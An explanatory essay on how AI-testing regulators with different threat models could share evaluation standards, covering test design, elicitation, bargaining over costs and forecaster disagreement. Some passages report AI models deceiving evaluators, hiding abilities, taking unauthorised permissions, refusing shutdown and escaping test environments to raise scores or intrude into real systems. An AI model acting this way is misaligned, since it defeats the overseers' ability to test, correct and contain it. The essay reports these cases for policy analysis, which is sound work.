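# Shared evaluation standards among regulators who disagree about threat models

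## What an evaluation standard is and why regulators want a common one

An AI evaluation standard is an agreed rule on how evaluators design, run, report or act on tests of AI models. An AI model is a trained system, such as the one behind a chatbot. Developers sell the same model in many countries, and several governments now run bodies that test them, each with its own idea of what could go wrong.

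In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found multiple vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the US government's testing centre apparently ran its own tests days before US export controls took the models offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The European Commission later questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and about reports that new AI models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). US policy that year centred on hacking, while the Commission was asking about AI systems that escape their developers' control. The main obstacle to a common standard is that a test built around one of these dangers may reveal little about the other.

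### How a threat model shapes a test

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. For example, it might measure how much the model would help someone obtain a biological weapon. A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm with the AI model, by which steps, and how likely and severe the harm is. A threshold is the test result, or level of risk, at which an agreed response is due, such as the developer holding back release until it has strengthened the safeguards.

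Suppose Regulator A fears an amateur working alone, and Regulator B fears a trained team with money and a laboratory. Both would say they test for biological risk, but they would build different tests.

The two regulators would first differ on whose skill the test should simulate. Regulator A would recruit volunteers with no training in biology, give half of them the AI model and the other half an ordinary search engine, and compare how well the two groups did. Regulator B would learn little from that, because the team it imagines already knows what the volunteers had to look up. It would need to test specialists on problems that specialists get stuck on. An AI model that explains textbooks well could score high on A's test and close to zero on B's.

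The two regulators might also choose different tools for the test. Regulator A might test the public product with its safeguards on, since that is what an amateur gets. Regulator B would want the safeguards off and specialist software attached, assuming that a well-funded team could arrange both. The US centre works partly in this way. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions that developers frequently supply AI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

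Even Regulator A cannot assume the safeguards will hold. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes covert tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. Its investigators got usable information from four commercial chatbots in under 12 hours each, in scenarios about explosives and the electrical grid. But they built their plans partly from outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked which details came from the chatbots and which came from elsewhere. This matters because an amateur may not be able to complete a plan that trained investigators can. GAO also accepted Anthropic's point that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance.

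The number of attempts allowed can determine whether an AI model crosses a threshold. Suppose the model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time. With twenty independent tries, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the threshold is 50%, the model is well below it with one try and well above it with twenty. The right counting rule depends on the threat model, because twenty tries help only a person who can tell the correct answer from the wrong ones. B's specialists can perhaps do this, but A's amateur probably cannot.

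### Four layers of a standard

Regulators can share a standard without agreeing on everything in it. A standard has four layers: terms and reporting, test procedure, assumptions about the threat, and thresholds with their consequences.

The terms and reporting layer of a standard defines words and specifies what an evaluator must disclose. AEF-1, a voluntary standard, already works at this layer. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for evaluators and includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives an example of its use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, and that it got four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Because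 of the disclosure, a regulator abroad can take the short testing time into account when weighing the result, whatever it believes about biological weapons. The US standards agency NIST announced in May 2026 that it has a group working on similar templates for documenting AI models and the tests run on them.

The test procedure covers how long evaluators get, how many attempts they count, how they check their results, and how much capability elicitation they do. Capability elicitation means the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out an AI model's best performance. Careless elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so two bodies that elicit differently can report different abilities for the same model.

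Regulator A and Regulator B differed because they made different assumptions about the threat. Governments have made less progress towards agreeing on these assumptions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), a group of ten governments' testing bodies, has agreed on some general principles of good testing. But AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as unresolved whether evaluations should use "risk models" at all, meaning theories of how the thing measured could lead to real harm.

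The last layer consists of thresholds and what follows when an AI model crosses them. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. By contrast, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin) describes a draft Chinese framework, from the developer Z.ai and the organisation Concordia, that sorts AI models into green, yellow and red zones. Green models can be published in full, yellow models get staged or restricted access, and red models must wait for a review before publication.

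The layers are not fully separable. Setting the number of attempts sensibly requires some view of the attacker, even though it looks like a matter of procedure. Two regulators can therefore agree that every report must state the number and still be unable to agree on what it should be.

### Uncertainty, rival beliefs and plain differences of interest

Regulators can fail to agree on the threat for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

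Model uncertainty means not knowing which account of cause and effect is true ("model" here means such an account, not an AI model). A regulator can have it even when no other regulator is involved. Regulator A, for example, may be unsure whether written advice is what amateurs lack, or whether they would fail at the laboratory bench however good the advice. It can hedge by testing for both, or pay for research.

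Regulators hold rival beliefs when they assign different probabilities to the same threat and still disagree after exchanging information. This can happen without either making a mistake. Suppose regulator A thinks it 10% likely that an amateur could succeed with an AI model's help, and regulator B thinks it 1% likely. Both then read the same study, whose result would be four times as likely if the threat were real as if it were not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, each multiplies their odds by four. A moves from odds of 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%, while B moves from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%.

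They differ because they started from different figures. Economists often assume a common prior, meaning that all parties held the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Under that assumption, A and B would have reached the same answer from the same study, and any remaining gap would point to an error or to evidence that one of them had not shared. The assumption seems a poor fit for threats with almost no track record, because there is little evidence on which to base the starting figures. With enough strong evidence, A and B would converge even from different starting figures, but for rare catastrophes they may have to act long before that happens.

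Research on biological risk can't resolve regulators' differences of interest or values. Two regulators could both settle on 4% and still want different rules, because one hosts the developer and would bear most of the losses from a delay, or because one puts more weight on rare disasters than on lost medical research. Some of these differences are on the public record. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the US centre's tasks.

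A rough way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that everyone learned the truth about the threat. Model uncertainty and rival beliefs would disappear, but conflicts of interest and values would remain. The cases are harder to distinguish in practice, because a regulator protecting its own industry has an incentive to present its position as a low estimate of the danger.

### What regulators stand to gain

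A practical reason for a common standard is that evaluators are short of staff and time. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If several governments could use the same good test, each would not have to rush its own.

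One regulator's testing can also affect safety in another's jurisdiction, an effect known as spillover. When a tester in London finds a flaw and the developer fixes it everywhere, people in Seoul are safer too, at no cost to the Korean government. But this also gives every regulator an incentive to let others pay for testing.

In an invented example, a thorough test costs 3 million and leads to repairs worth 2 million to each of two regulators. Neither will spend 3 million to gain 2 million, so nobody runs the test. This is the non-cooperative outcome, in which each regulator does what is best for itself given what the others do. If they split the cost so that each pays less than 2 million, both are better off than without a deal.

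Many splits meet that condition, and the two parties will prefer different ones. A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one. One such rule is to divide the total gain equally, so each party pays 1.5.

Now suppose one regulator thinks the threat is less likely and values the repairs at only 1.2 million. It will pay at most that much, so the more worried regulator must pay at least 1.8 million. They can still make a deal, but their disagreement has cut the gain from 1 million to 0.2 million and moved most of the cost onto the more worried regulator. If the sceptical regulator valued the repairs at less than 1 million, no deal would be possible.

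The example leaves out a drawback of a common test. When A and B test separately, they cover both the amateur and the trained team. If they save money by adopting only A's test, neither tests for the trained team.

### Who evaluates in late 2026, and with what legal power

Of the bodies described here, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office starts with formal requests for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can run its own evaluation under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent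 the first requests in August, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The powers are still largely untried. Uuk summarises an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to check them.

The UK's AISI has no direct regulatory powers. It is far better funded than its US counterpart, and Transformer credits it with more influence inside government, where its findings inform regulation by other bodies.

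The US centre is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre tests under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. In November the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Lee and Hedlin give $15 million. Both figures are a small fraction of AISI's budget.

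Nobody in the US government or at the developers is legally required to heed the centre. Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, and the White House announced that the resulting voluntary framework was complete without having published it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Liu (2026), in *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and judges who meets it, with no outside check. The Commerce Department did block Mythos and Fable, but it used export controls, and the centre's evaluations seem to have had little to do with the decision. A bill introduced in November would make NSA review compulsory for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks, according to MeriTalk's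 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

China has roughly the reverse arrangement. Its government has wide authority over technology companies, and the Cyberspace Administration of China has recently required security testing and protection against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin find no central testing body. Several bodies share oversight, including the Cyberspace Administration, the ministries for industry and for science, and the state planning commission. Many of the most experienced specialists work in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's AI models.

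China is also outside the Network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they changed its name and the UK became coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members work together to compare methods and align practice. They completed their first guidance document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

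Many of the bodies that would write a common standard test AI models but do not regulate them. AISI and CAISI can agree with the AI Office on report templates, elicitation and even a threat model, but someone else in London or Washington would have to promise to keep a model off the market when it crosses a threshold.

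## Identifying what the regulators disagree about

Regulators who reject each other's tests can all say that the tests measure the wrong thing, but mean different things by it. One may regard the harm as another agency's job. Another may expect the harm to happen by a different route, think it too unlikely to be worth the money, or want to spare its own companies a delay. More research would help with only some of these objections, so the regulators need to know which one they face before they pay for a joint test.

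Regulators can sort their dispute by answering six questions: which harms are in scope, how a harm would come about, how likely it is, how a test bears on it, how much risk is acceptable, and whose industry pays. Each regulator should write down its answers before seeing the other's, so that neither can adjust its figures to suit its bargaining position. They should also agree on who would cause a harm before comparing how likely it is. If Regulator A has an amateur in mind and Regulator B a trained team, their probabilities describe different events.

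### Six questions, and what evidence could answer them

Each regulator settles scope by listing the harms its tests must cover. Whether voter manipulation belongs on the list depends on values and on the regulator's legal duties, so no experiment can answer the question. The regulator's statutes, remit and budget show what it has already committed to, and reading them may end the argument early.

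The regulators then write out how each harm would come about, step by step, starting with who does it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that evaluators routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated or inconsistent, and offers a scheme for describing attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this step-by-step approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined them into an estimate for the whole. Jackson and colleagues doubt that the method carries over to AI unchanged, because it assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Two regulators can still use it just to find the step they disagree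 about. Incident records and interviews with specialists can show which steps an attacker could not skip.

Writing out the steps also makes a dispute about likelihood easier to handle. Suppose again that A gives an amateur a 10% chance of success with an AI model's help, and B gives 1%. Both think the amateur has an 80% chance of getting usable instructions and, with those instructions, a 50% chance of obtaining the materials. A then puts the chance of completing the laboratory work at 25%, and B puts it at 2.5%. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10% for A and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 1% for B. The tenfold gap comes entirely from their estimates for the laboratory step. A trial in which novices do real laboratory work would address this disagreement, but another test of the AI model's written answers would not, however well designed.

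Regulators may also disagree about how a test bears on the threat. Each can state beforehand how much more likely a high score would be if the threat were real than if it were not. If A says four times as likely and B says equally likely, B considers the test uninformative, and no result should change its view of the threat. Evaluators can study this disagreement by checking whether people or AI models that score well on the test also do well at the real task.

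If regulators agree on a probability and still want different rules, they disagree about acceptable risk. They can check by asking whether both would hold the AI model back if they knew the chance of a catastrophe was 4%. Evidence can't settle how much risk is acceptable, though a regulator's past decisions on medicines or reactors may show whether it is being consistent. Governments may agree more than their rhetoric suggests about what counts as a catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses a threshold of at least billions of dollars in damage, and finds it consistent with both the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and California's definition of "catastrophic risk". Two governments that agree on this level of severity can still tolerate different odds of the event.

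The last question, whose industry pays, requires financial accounts more than experiments, because regulators need to know which developers would face delays, for how long, and at what loss. Accountants can estimate the losses, but regulators would have to bargain over how to divide them. A useful check is to ask a regulator whether it would still object if the cost fell on foreign companies.

### What the official documents name

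The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists four "systemic risks" that a developer must always consider. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), these are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers must also follow a set process to look for others. The Code is much less specific about how the harms would happen. It calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the phrase and that experts do not agree on what it means.

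China's nearest equivalent is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and wider effects on society. The inherent risks include AI models taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators or hiding their abilities. A boxed passage cites reports of AI models that refused to shut down, and of others that escaped test environments and broke into real systems to raise their scores.

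The list also goes well beyond the concerns of Western testing bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described how the previous edition added CBRN misuse and effects on jobs to the Communist Party's long-standing worry about "information content risks". OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, found that the new edition includes several items that US documents do not, including threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity.

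The US centre (CAISI) works on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and also examines foreign AI models for security flaws and hidden behaviour. In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and narrowed its remit. It said AISI would work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI also studies loss of control and how AI influences people's opinions.

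Singapore has given more attention to language and culture. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge in which testers from nine Asian countries probed four AI models for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. According to OhmyNews, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, focuses instead on where people use AI, chiefly in ten "high-impact" fields such as health care, hiring, lending and transport.

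| Body or document | Harms it puts first | Legal weight | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law | Four fixed risks, plus a duty to look for more |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Voluntary agreements | Examines foreign AI models as a possible threat |
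| UK institute (AISI) | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, crime, loss of control | No regulatory powers | Government took bias and free speech out of its focus |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Flawed AI models and data, misuse, autonomous attacks, loss of control, social effects | Guidance, with binding rules elsewhere | Counts foreign export controls as a safety risk |
| Singapore's testing challenge | Cultural bias | Voluntary | Compares behaviour across languages |
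| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Harm in ten high-impact fields | Binding law | Starts from the use, whatever the AI model's abilities |

The first four rows include misuse for cyberattacks. They also include misuse for weapons, since OhmyNews finds that the Chinese framework covers all the catastrophic risks debated in the United States. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* presents the principle of testing for dangerous capabilities before release as the strongest point of agreement between Washington and Beijing.

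Part of Singapore's work is relevant to testing for harms that every regulator lists, even though the work looks like a difference of scope. A safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in English may fail to block the same request in Malay. Attackers can write in any language, so even a regulator with no interest in cultural bias has reason to care about this.

### Separating disagreement from mandate

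A body may leave a harm off its list because someone else handles it, so an omission doesn't show that the body thinks the harm is unreal. The EU Code has no fixed entry for discrimination in hiring, but the AI Act covers hiring separately as a high-risk use. The US centre's stated priorities do not include loss of control, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents as a subject that Washington and Beijing need to discuss, according to The Indian Express.

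The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with Chinese and foreign contributors, acknowledges that military AI brings safety risks but excludes it as outside the report's research focus. Regulators can be similarly clear by stating whether they omit a harm because they consider it unlikely, lack the authority to test for it, or leave it to a named agency.

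Regulators' legal mandates also explain part of their difference over when to test. In an interview with The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao explained that China's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Officials can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing right to be in a laboratory during training. Framework 3.0 asks developers to check safety during training, but only as guidance. So a Chinese official who declines to join a test halfway through training may do so because they lack a legal basis for it, not because they reject the threat model. Zhao would not estimate what percentage of the difference comes from regulatory design and what percentage from strategic rivalry, because each affects the other.

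One difference that remains after this check is how urgent loss of control is. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on how they frame and rank them. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts the risk but considers it unlikely in the near term, and so gives it medium-to-low priority. The World Internet Conference report lists misuse, false information and failures of critical systems among the harms already under way, and calls the conditions for a catastrophe "insufficiently understood". Even so, and apparently without an agreed probability of catastrophe, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences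 may be widespread and hard to reverse.

Another real disagreement is about who the attacker is. China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that advanced US AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The US centre looks for dangers in Chinese AI models. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it reported that the developer's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. Both governments therefore treat political content as a security matter, but they have opposite ideas of which content is the threat, and better measurement can't resolve that disagreement.

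The regulators openly raise the question of whose industry bears the burden. TC260 lists export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk, alongside faulty components. The US centre has the task of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Chinese developers favour open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify, and which nobody can recall after release. Strict testing before release would therefore weigh more on them than on a US company that can patch or withdraw a hosted product. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

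### Measuring how much each difference matters

Finding that two regulators differ over scope and measurement does not show which difference matters more, but finance researchers have developed a way to measure this. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) studied six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record. The correlations between pairs of agencies averaged only 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, although investors use the ratings as if they measured the same thing.

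The three economists sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices. They then estimated the weight each agency gave each category and split the gap between ratings into differences in scope, measurement and weight. Scope differences come from categories only one agency covers. When both agencies cover a category, measurement differences come from scoring the same company differently, and weight differences come from giving the category different importance.

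Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. So the agencies mostly disagreed about facts they were all trying to record, and very little about what mattered most. An agency that thought well of a company overall also tended to score it well in particular categories, a pattern called the "rater effect".

The arithmetic carries over to AI evaluations. For a category that both regulators cover, let s be the score each gives, w the weight each uses, and w* a common weight. Then:

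measurement = (s_B − s_A) × w*

weight = s_B × (w_B − w*) − s_A × (w_A − w*)

Scope is the amount that categories used only by B add to B's total, minus the amount that categories used only by A add to A's total. The three parts add up to the difference between the two totals.

Suppose two regulators score the same AI model for danger out of 100. A scores it 60 for biology and 40 for hacking, weights them equally, and gets 50. B scores it 70 for hacking, with a weight of 0.8, and 20 for manipulation, with a weight of 0.2, and gets 60. The totals differ by only 10 points, but the underlying disagreements are larger. The difference in scope alone would put A 26 points ahead, because biology, which only A counts, adds 30 points to A's total, while manipulation, which only B counts, adds 4 to B's. Using the average of their hacking weights, 0.65, the difference in measurement puts B 19.5 points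 ahead, and the difference in weight adds another 16.5. These differences nearly cancel out here, but they might not on another AI model, and the regulators would then be surprised to find their totals far apart.

Berg and his colleagues could estimate the weights from hundreds of companies, but few AI models have gone through full tests by several governments, so regulators would probably have to state their weights outright. Many regulators also don't add up scores, because one alarming result is enough to trigger a response. In that case, they can exchange one element at a time. Regulator A reruns its decision with regulator B's list of harms, then with B's test results, then with B's threshold, and sees which exchange changes the outcome. If only the test results change it, the regulators should compare their tools, prompts and number of attempts before they argue about values.

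The 56% figure comes from company ratings and shouldn't be expected to hold for AI. The rater effect is a more useful warning, because an evaluator who already considers an AI model dangerous may grade its ambiguous answers harshly. To reduce this bias, the two bodies could exchange transcripts with the model's name removed and grade each other's.

### An experiment with worried and unworried forecasters

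When the dispute is about likelihood, an obvious remedy is to have the two sides debate it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in spring 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design the inquiry together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. The institute recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried were all specialists in the field, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks they discussed the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

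The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. These final estimates are odds of about 1:4 and 1:832, so to reach the worried group's estimate, the sceptics would have needed evidence about 200 times more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one.

The search for decisive events was little more successful. One candidate was a finding by an evaluation group such as METR that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by about one percentage point.

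The researchers concluded that neither misunderstanding each other's arguments nor having different expectations for the next few years explained much of the gap between the groups. Different long-run expectations explained much more, and the groups also seemed to differ in how quickly they generally thought the world changes. They disagreed most about whether one particular harm would occur by a particular date. Their forecasts were much closer when the question was whether AI would have severe effects within a thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The worried group gave this a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%.

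The study's twenty-two volunteers are a weak basis for predicting how government scientists would behave, and regulators usually argue about narrower threats that are easier to test. The participants also made their forecasts long before summer 2026. That summer, The Standard reports, OpenAI agents escaped and intruded into the model platform Hugging Face, and Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, got past a test environment at AISI. The 2023 figures don't show how much the participants would disagree today.

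### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

The clearest sign that two regulators have misjudged what they disagree about is that new evidence changes neither one's position. Both may have expected the result, though, so they should record their predictions before the test. If the result surprised at least one of them and neither changed its position, they were probably arguing about something the test doesn't measure.

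When the evidence does move the regulators, the way their odds change shows what they disagree about. If both raise their odds by the same factor and remain far apart, they differ in their starting beliefs. If A's odds rise and B's do not, they disagree about how the test bears on the threat and should examine the test. If their probabilities meet and they still want different rules, the dispute was about acceptable risk or cost.

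Something like this last pattern appeared between the United States and China in 2026. Officials in both countries came to name AI agents beyond human control as a danger, and the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. But *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down. In November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Another demonstration that AI agents can escape would probably not change either position much, because the two sides still disagree about who would have to hold back.

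Regulators can also make the opposite mistake of treating an honest difference of belief as a cover for self-interest. The state newspaper China Daily called American proposals for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA. A Western official could just as easily dismiss the Chinese think tank's low ranking of loss of control as a way to protect Chinese developers. But the think tank ranked it low because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term, and evidence could overturn that judgment. Before assuming bad faith, the official could ask the think tank's researchers which test result or incident would make them raise the ranking.

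## Working out whether a joint standard would leave the regulators better off

Once two regulators know what they disagree about, they have to decide whether a common standard is worth having. If both understand what a deal will do, the usual argument in favour holds: neither will sign unless it expects to gain, so any deal that both sign must leave both better off. But when regulators hold rival beliefs, at least one is mistaken, and it can sign a deal that harms it.

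Economists studied this problem in the 1980s, when the large industrial countries were debating whether to coordinate their monetary and budget policies. Each government's choices affected the others, and nobody knew exactly how. The same is true of governments that test AI models. But the economists had rival numerical models of the world economy, and could use them to count how often an agreement would backfire.

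### Two governments and ten economic models

A central bank that expands the money supply usually raises output at home. The expansion also affects other countries, because the home country's currency tends to fall, which makes its exports cheaper, and because its citizens have more to spend on imports. A government acting alone has no reason to count these effects on foreigners. If every government counted them, all could in principle do better.

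Frankel and Rockett (1988), in *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree*, asked what happens when governments misjudge the effects of their policies. They used a Brookings Institution exercise in which Ralph Bryant and Dale Henderson had asked the teams behind twelve leading economic models to simulate the same policy changes. The results varied widely, and economists did not even agree on whether a US monetary expansion raised or lowered output in the other industrial countries. An earlier version of the study, *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policy-Makers Disagree on the Model* (Frankel and Rockett, 1986), reports that a 1% increase in the US money supply lowered those countries' output by 0.175% in the second year in the Federal Reserve's model, but raised it by 0.1% in two others.

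Suppose the US government believes the Federal Reserve's economic model and Europe believes the OECD's. Each wants to keep its output and current account (roughly, its trade balance) close to target, and its loss grows with the square of the distance from each target. Frankel and Rockett first calculate the outcome without cooperation, in which each government chooses its own money supply.

They then let the two governments bargain using the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the pair of money supplies that maximises the product of the two gains. Each government measures its gain by its own belief. In this case both agree to expand their money supplies, the United States by 0.36% and Europe by 1.59%, and each expects higher output and little damage to its current account.

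The last step is to assume that one economic model is true and use it to calculate the agreement's effects. Both sides gain if the model called LINK is true, but the agreement does harm if any of three others is.

If the United States and Europe may each believe any one of ten economic models, and any one of the ten may be true, there are 1,000 combinations. Monetary coordination made the United States better off in only 546 of them.

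Even 546 makes the deals look too favorable, because in 100 of the 1,000 combinations the US government's belief is true, so it cannot lose from a deal it has accepted. If all 100 count as gains, the other 900 contain 446 gains, slightly less than half.

Governments with such different beliefs can still reach an agreement. Each has already set its own policy at a point where a small change in either direction would leave it barely worse off, while a small change in the other government's policy can matter to it a good deal. So there is nearly always some exchange of small changes that both expect to benefit from.

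Running an agreement also takes resources, though, which can deter a government that expects only a small gain from joining. Frankel and Rockett cite the economist Richard Cooper's history of public health. Governments first proposed international cooperation against disease early in the 19th century, when doctors disagreed about whether travellers carried disease across borders. Cooperation began only around 1900, after doctors had agreed on how diseases spread.

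### Why the published counts differ

The research went through several versions, and their totals are easy to confuse.

| Version | Who bargains | Economic models | Combinations counted | Combinations with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankel (1986), in *The Sources of Disagreement Among International Macro Models* | One country's central bank and fiscal authority | 11 | 1,210 | 667 in the text, 819 in the abstract |
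| Frankel and Rockett, 1986, monetary policy | United States and Europe | 8 | 512 | 289 for the United States |
| Frankel and Rockett, 1986, monetary and budget policy | United States and Europe | 8 | 512 | 282 for the United States |
| Frankel and Rockett, 1988, monetary policy | United States and Europe | 10 | 1,000 | 546 for the United States |

In the version Frankel wrote alone, the two parties belong to the same government and want the same things. They still bargain, because each believes the other is setting its policy wrongly. He pictures each "cursing the stupidity of the other". Two regulators with identical values but different threat models could be in a similar position.

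Eleven economic models give 1,331 combinations. Frankel left out the 121 in which the central bank and the fiscal authority believe in the same model, since they then have nothing to bargain over, leaving 1,210. The later studies kept such cases because the United States and Europe have different goals, so they have something to negotiate even when they agree about how the economy works.

These differences in design do not explain why Frankel's abstract reports 819 gains while his text reports 667 gains and 477 losses. Counting the 66 cases with no perceptible effect as gains would raise the total only to 733. The text's figure is probably safer to use because it comes with a count of losses and amounts to 55% of the cases, close to the share in the other versions.

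The 1986 working paper by Frankel and Rockett has a similar discrepancy that is easier to explain. The text reports that the US gained in 282 of 512 combinations and lost in 228 when the governments could also change public spending. The abstract gives 183 gains, which counts only the 336 combinations in which the US belief, the European belief and the truth are all different.

This smaller group, in which neither party understood the economy correctly, is probably the best guide for regulators, who may well both be wrong about a new threat. Agreeing on a policy led to gains only slightly more often than losses. With monetary policy alone, the United States gained in 168 of the 336 cases and lost in 156. The corresponding group in Frankel's study had 490 gains and 471 losses.

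The counts treat every economic model as equally likely to be true and ignore the size of each gain or loss. In one of Frankel's cases, the central bank and the fiscal authority agree on looser money and tighter public spending, a mix many economists recommended to the United States at the time. They expect gains of 0.0034 and 0.0029 on his scale. If the Liverpool model is true, the country loses 0.0128, about four times as much as either expected to gain. If the VAR model is true, it gains 0.0203. So a government can't decide whether to take the risk from the share of successes alone.

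### The same calculation for two testing bodies

An invented example makes it possible to follow the same reasoning for AI evaluations. Suppose regulators A and B each choose how much testing to do, and call their levels of testing s_A and s_B. Regulator A's payoff is:

a·s_A + b·s_B − s_A²/2

Here a is the value to A of a unit of its own testing, and b, the spillover, is the value to A of a unit of B's testing. The last term is the cost, which rises faster than the amount of testing because experienced testers are scarce and each extra test is harder to staff. B's payoff has the same form with the letters swapped.

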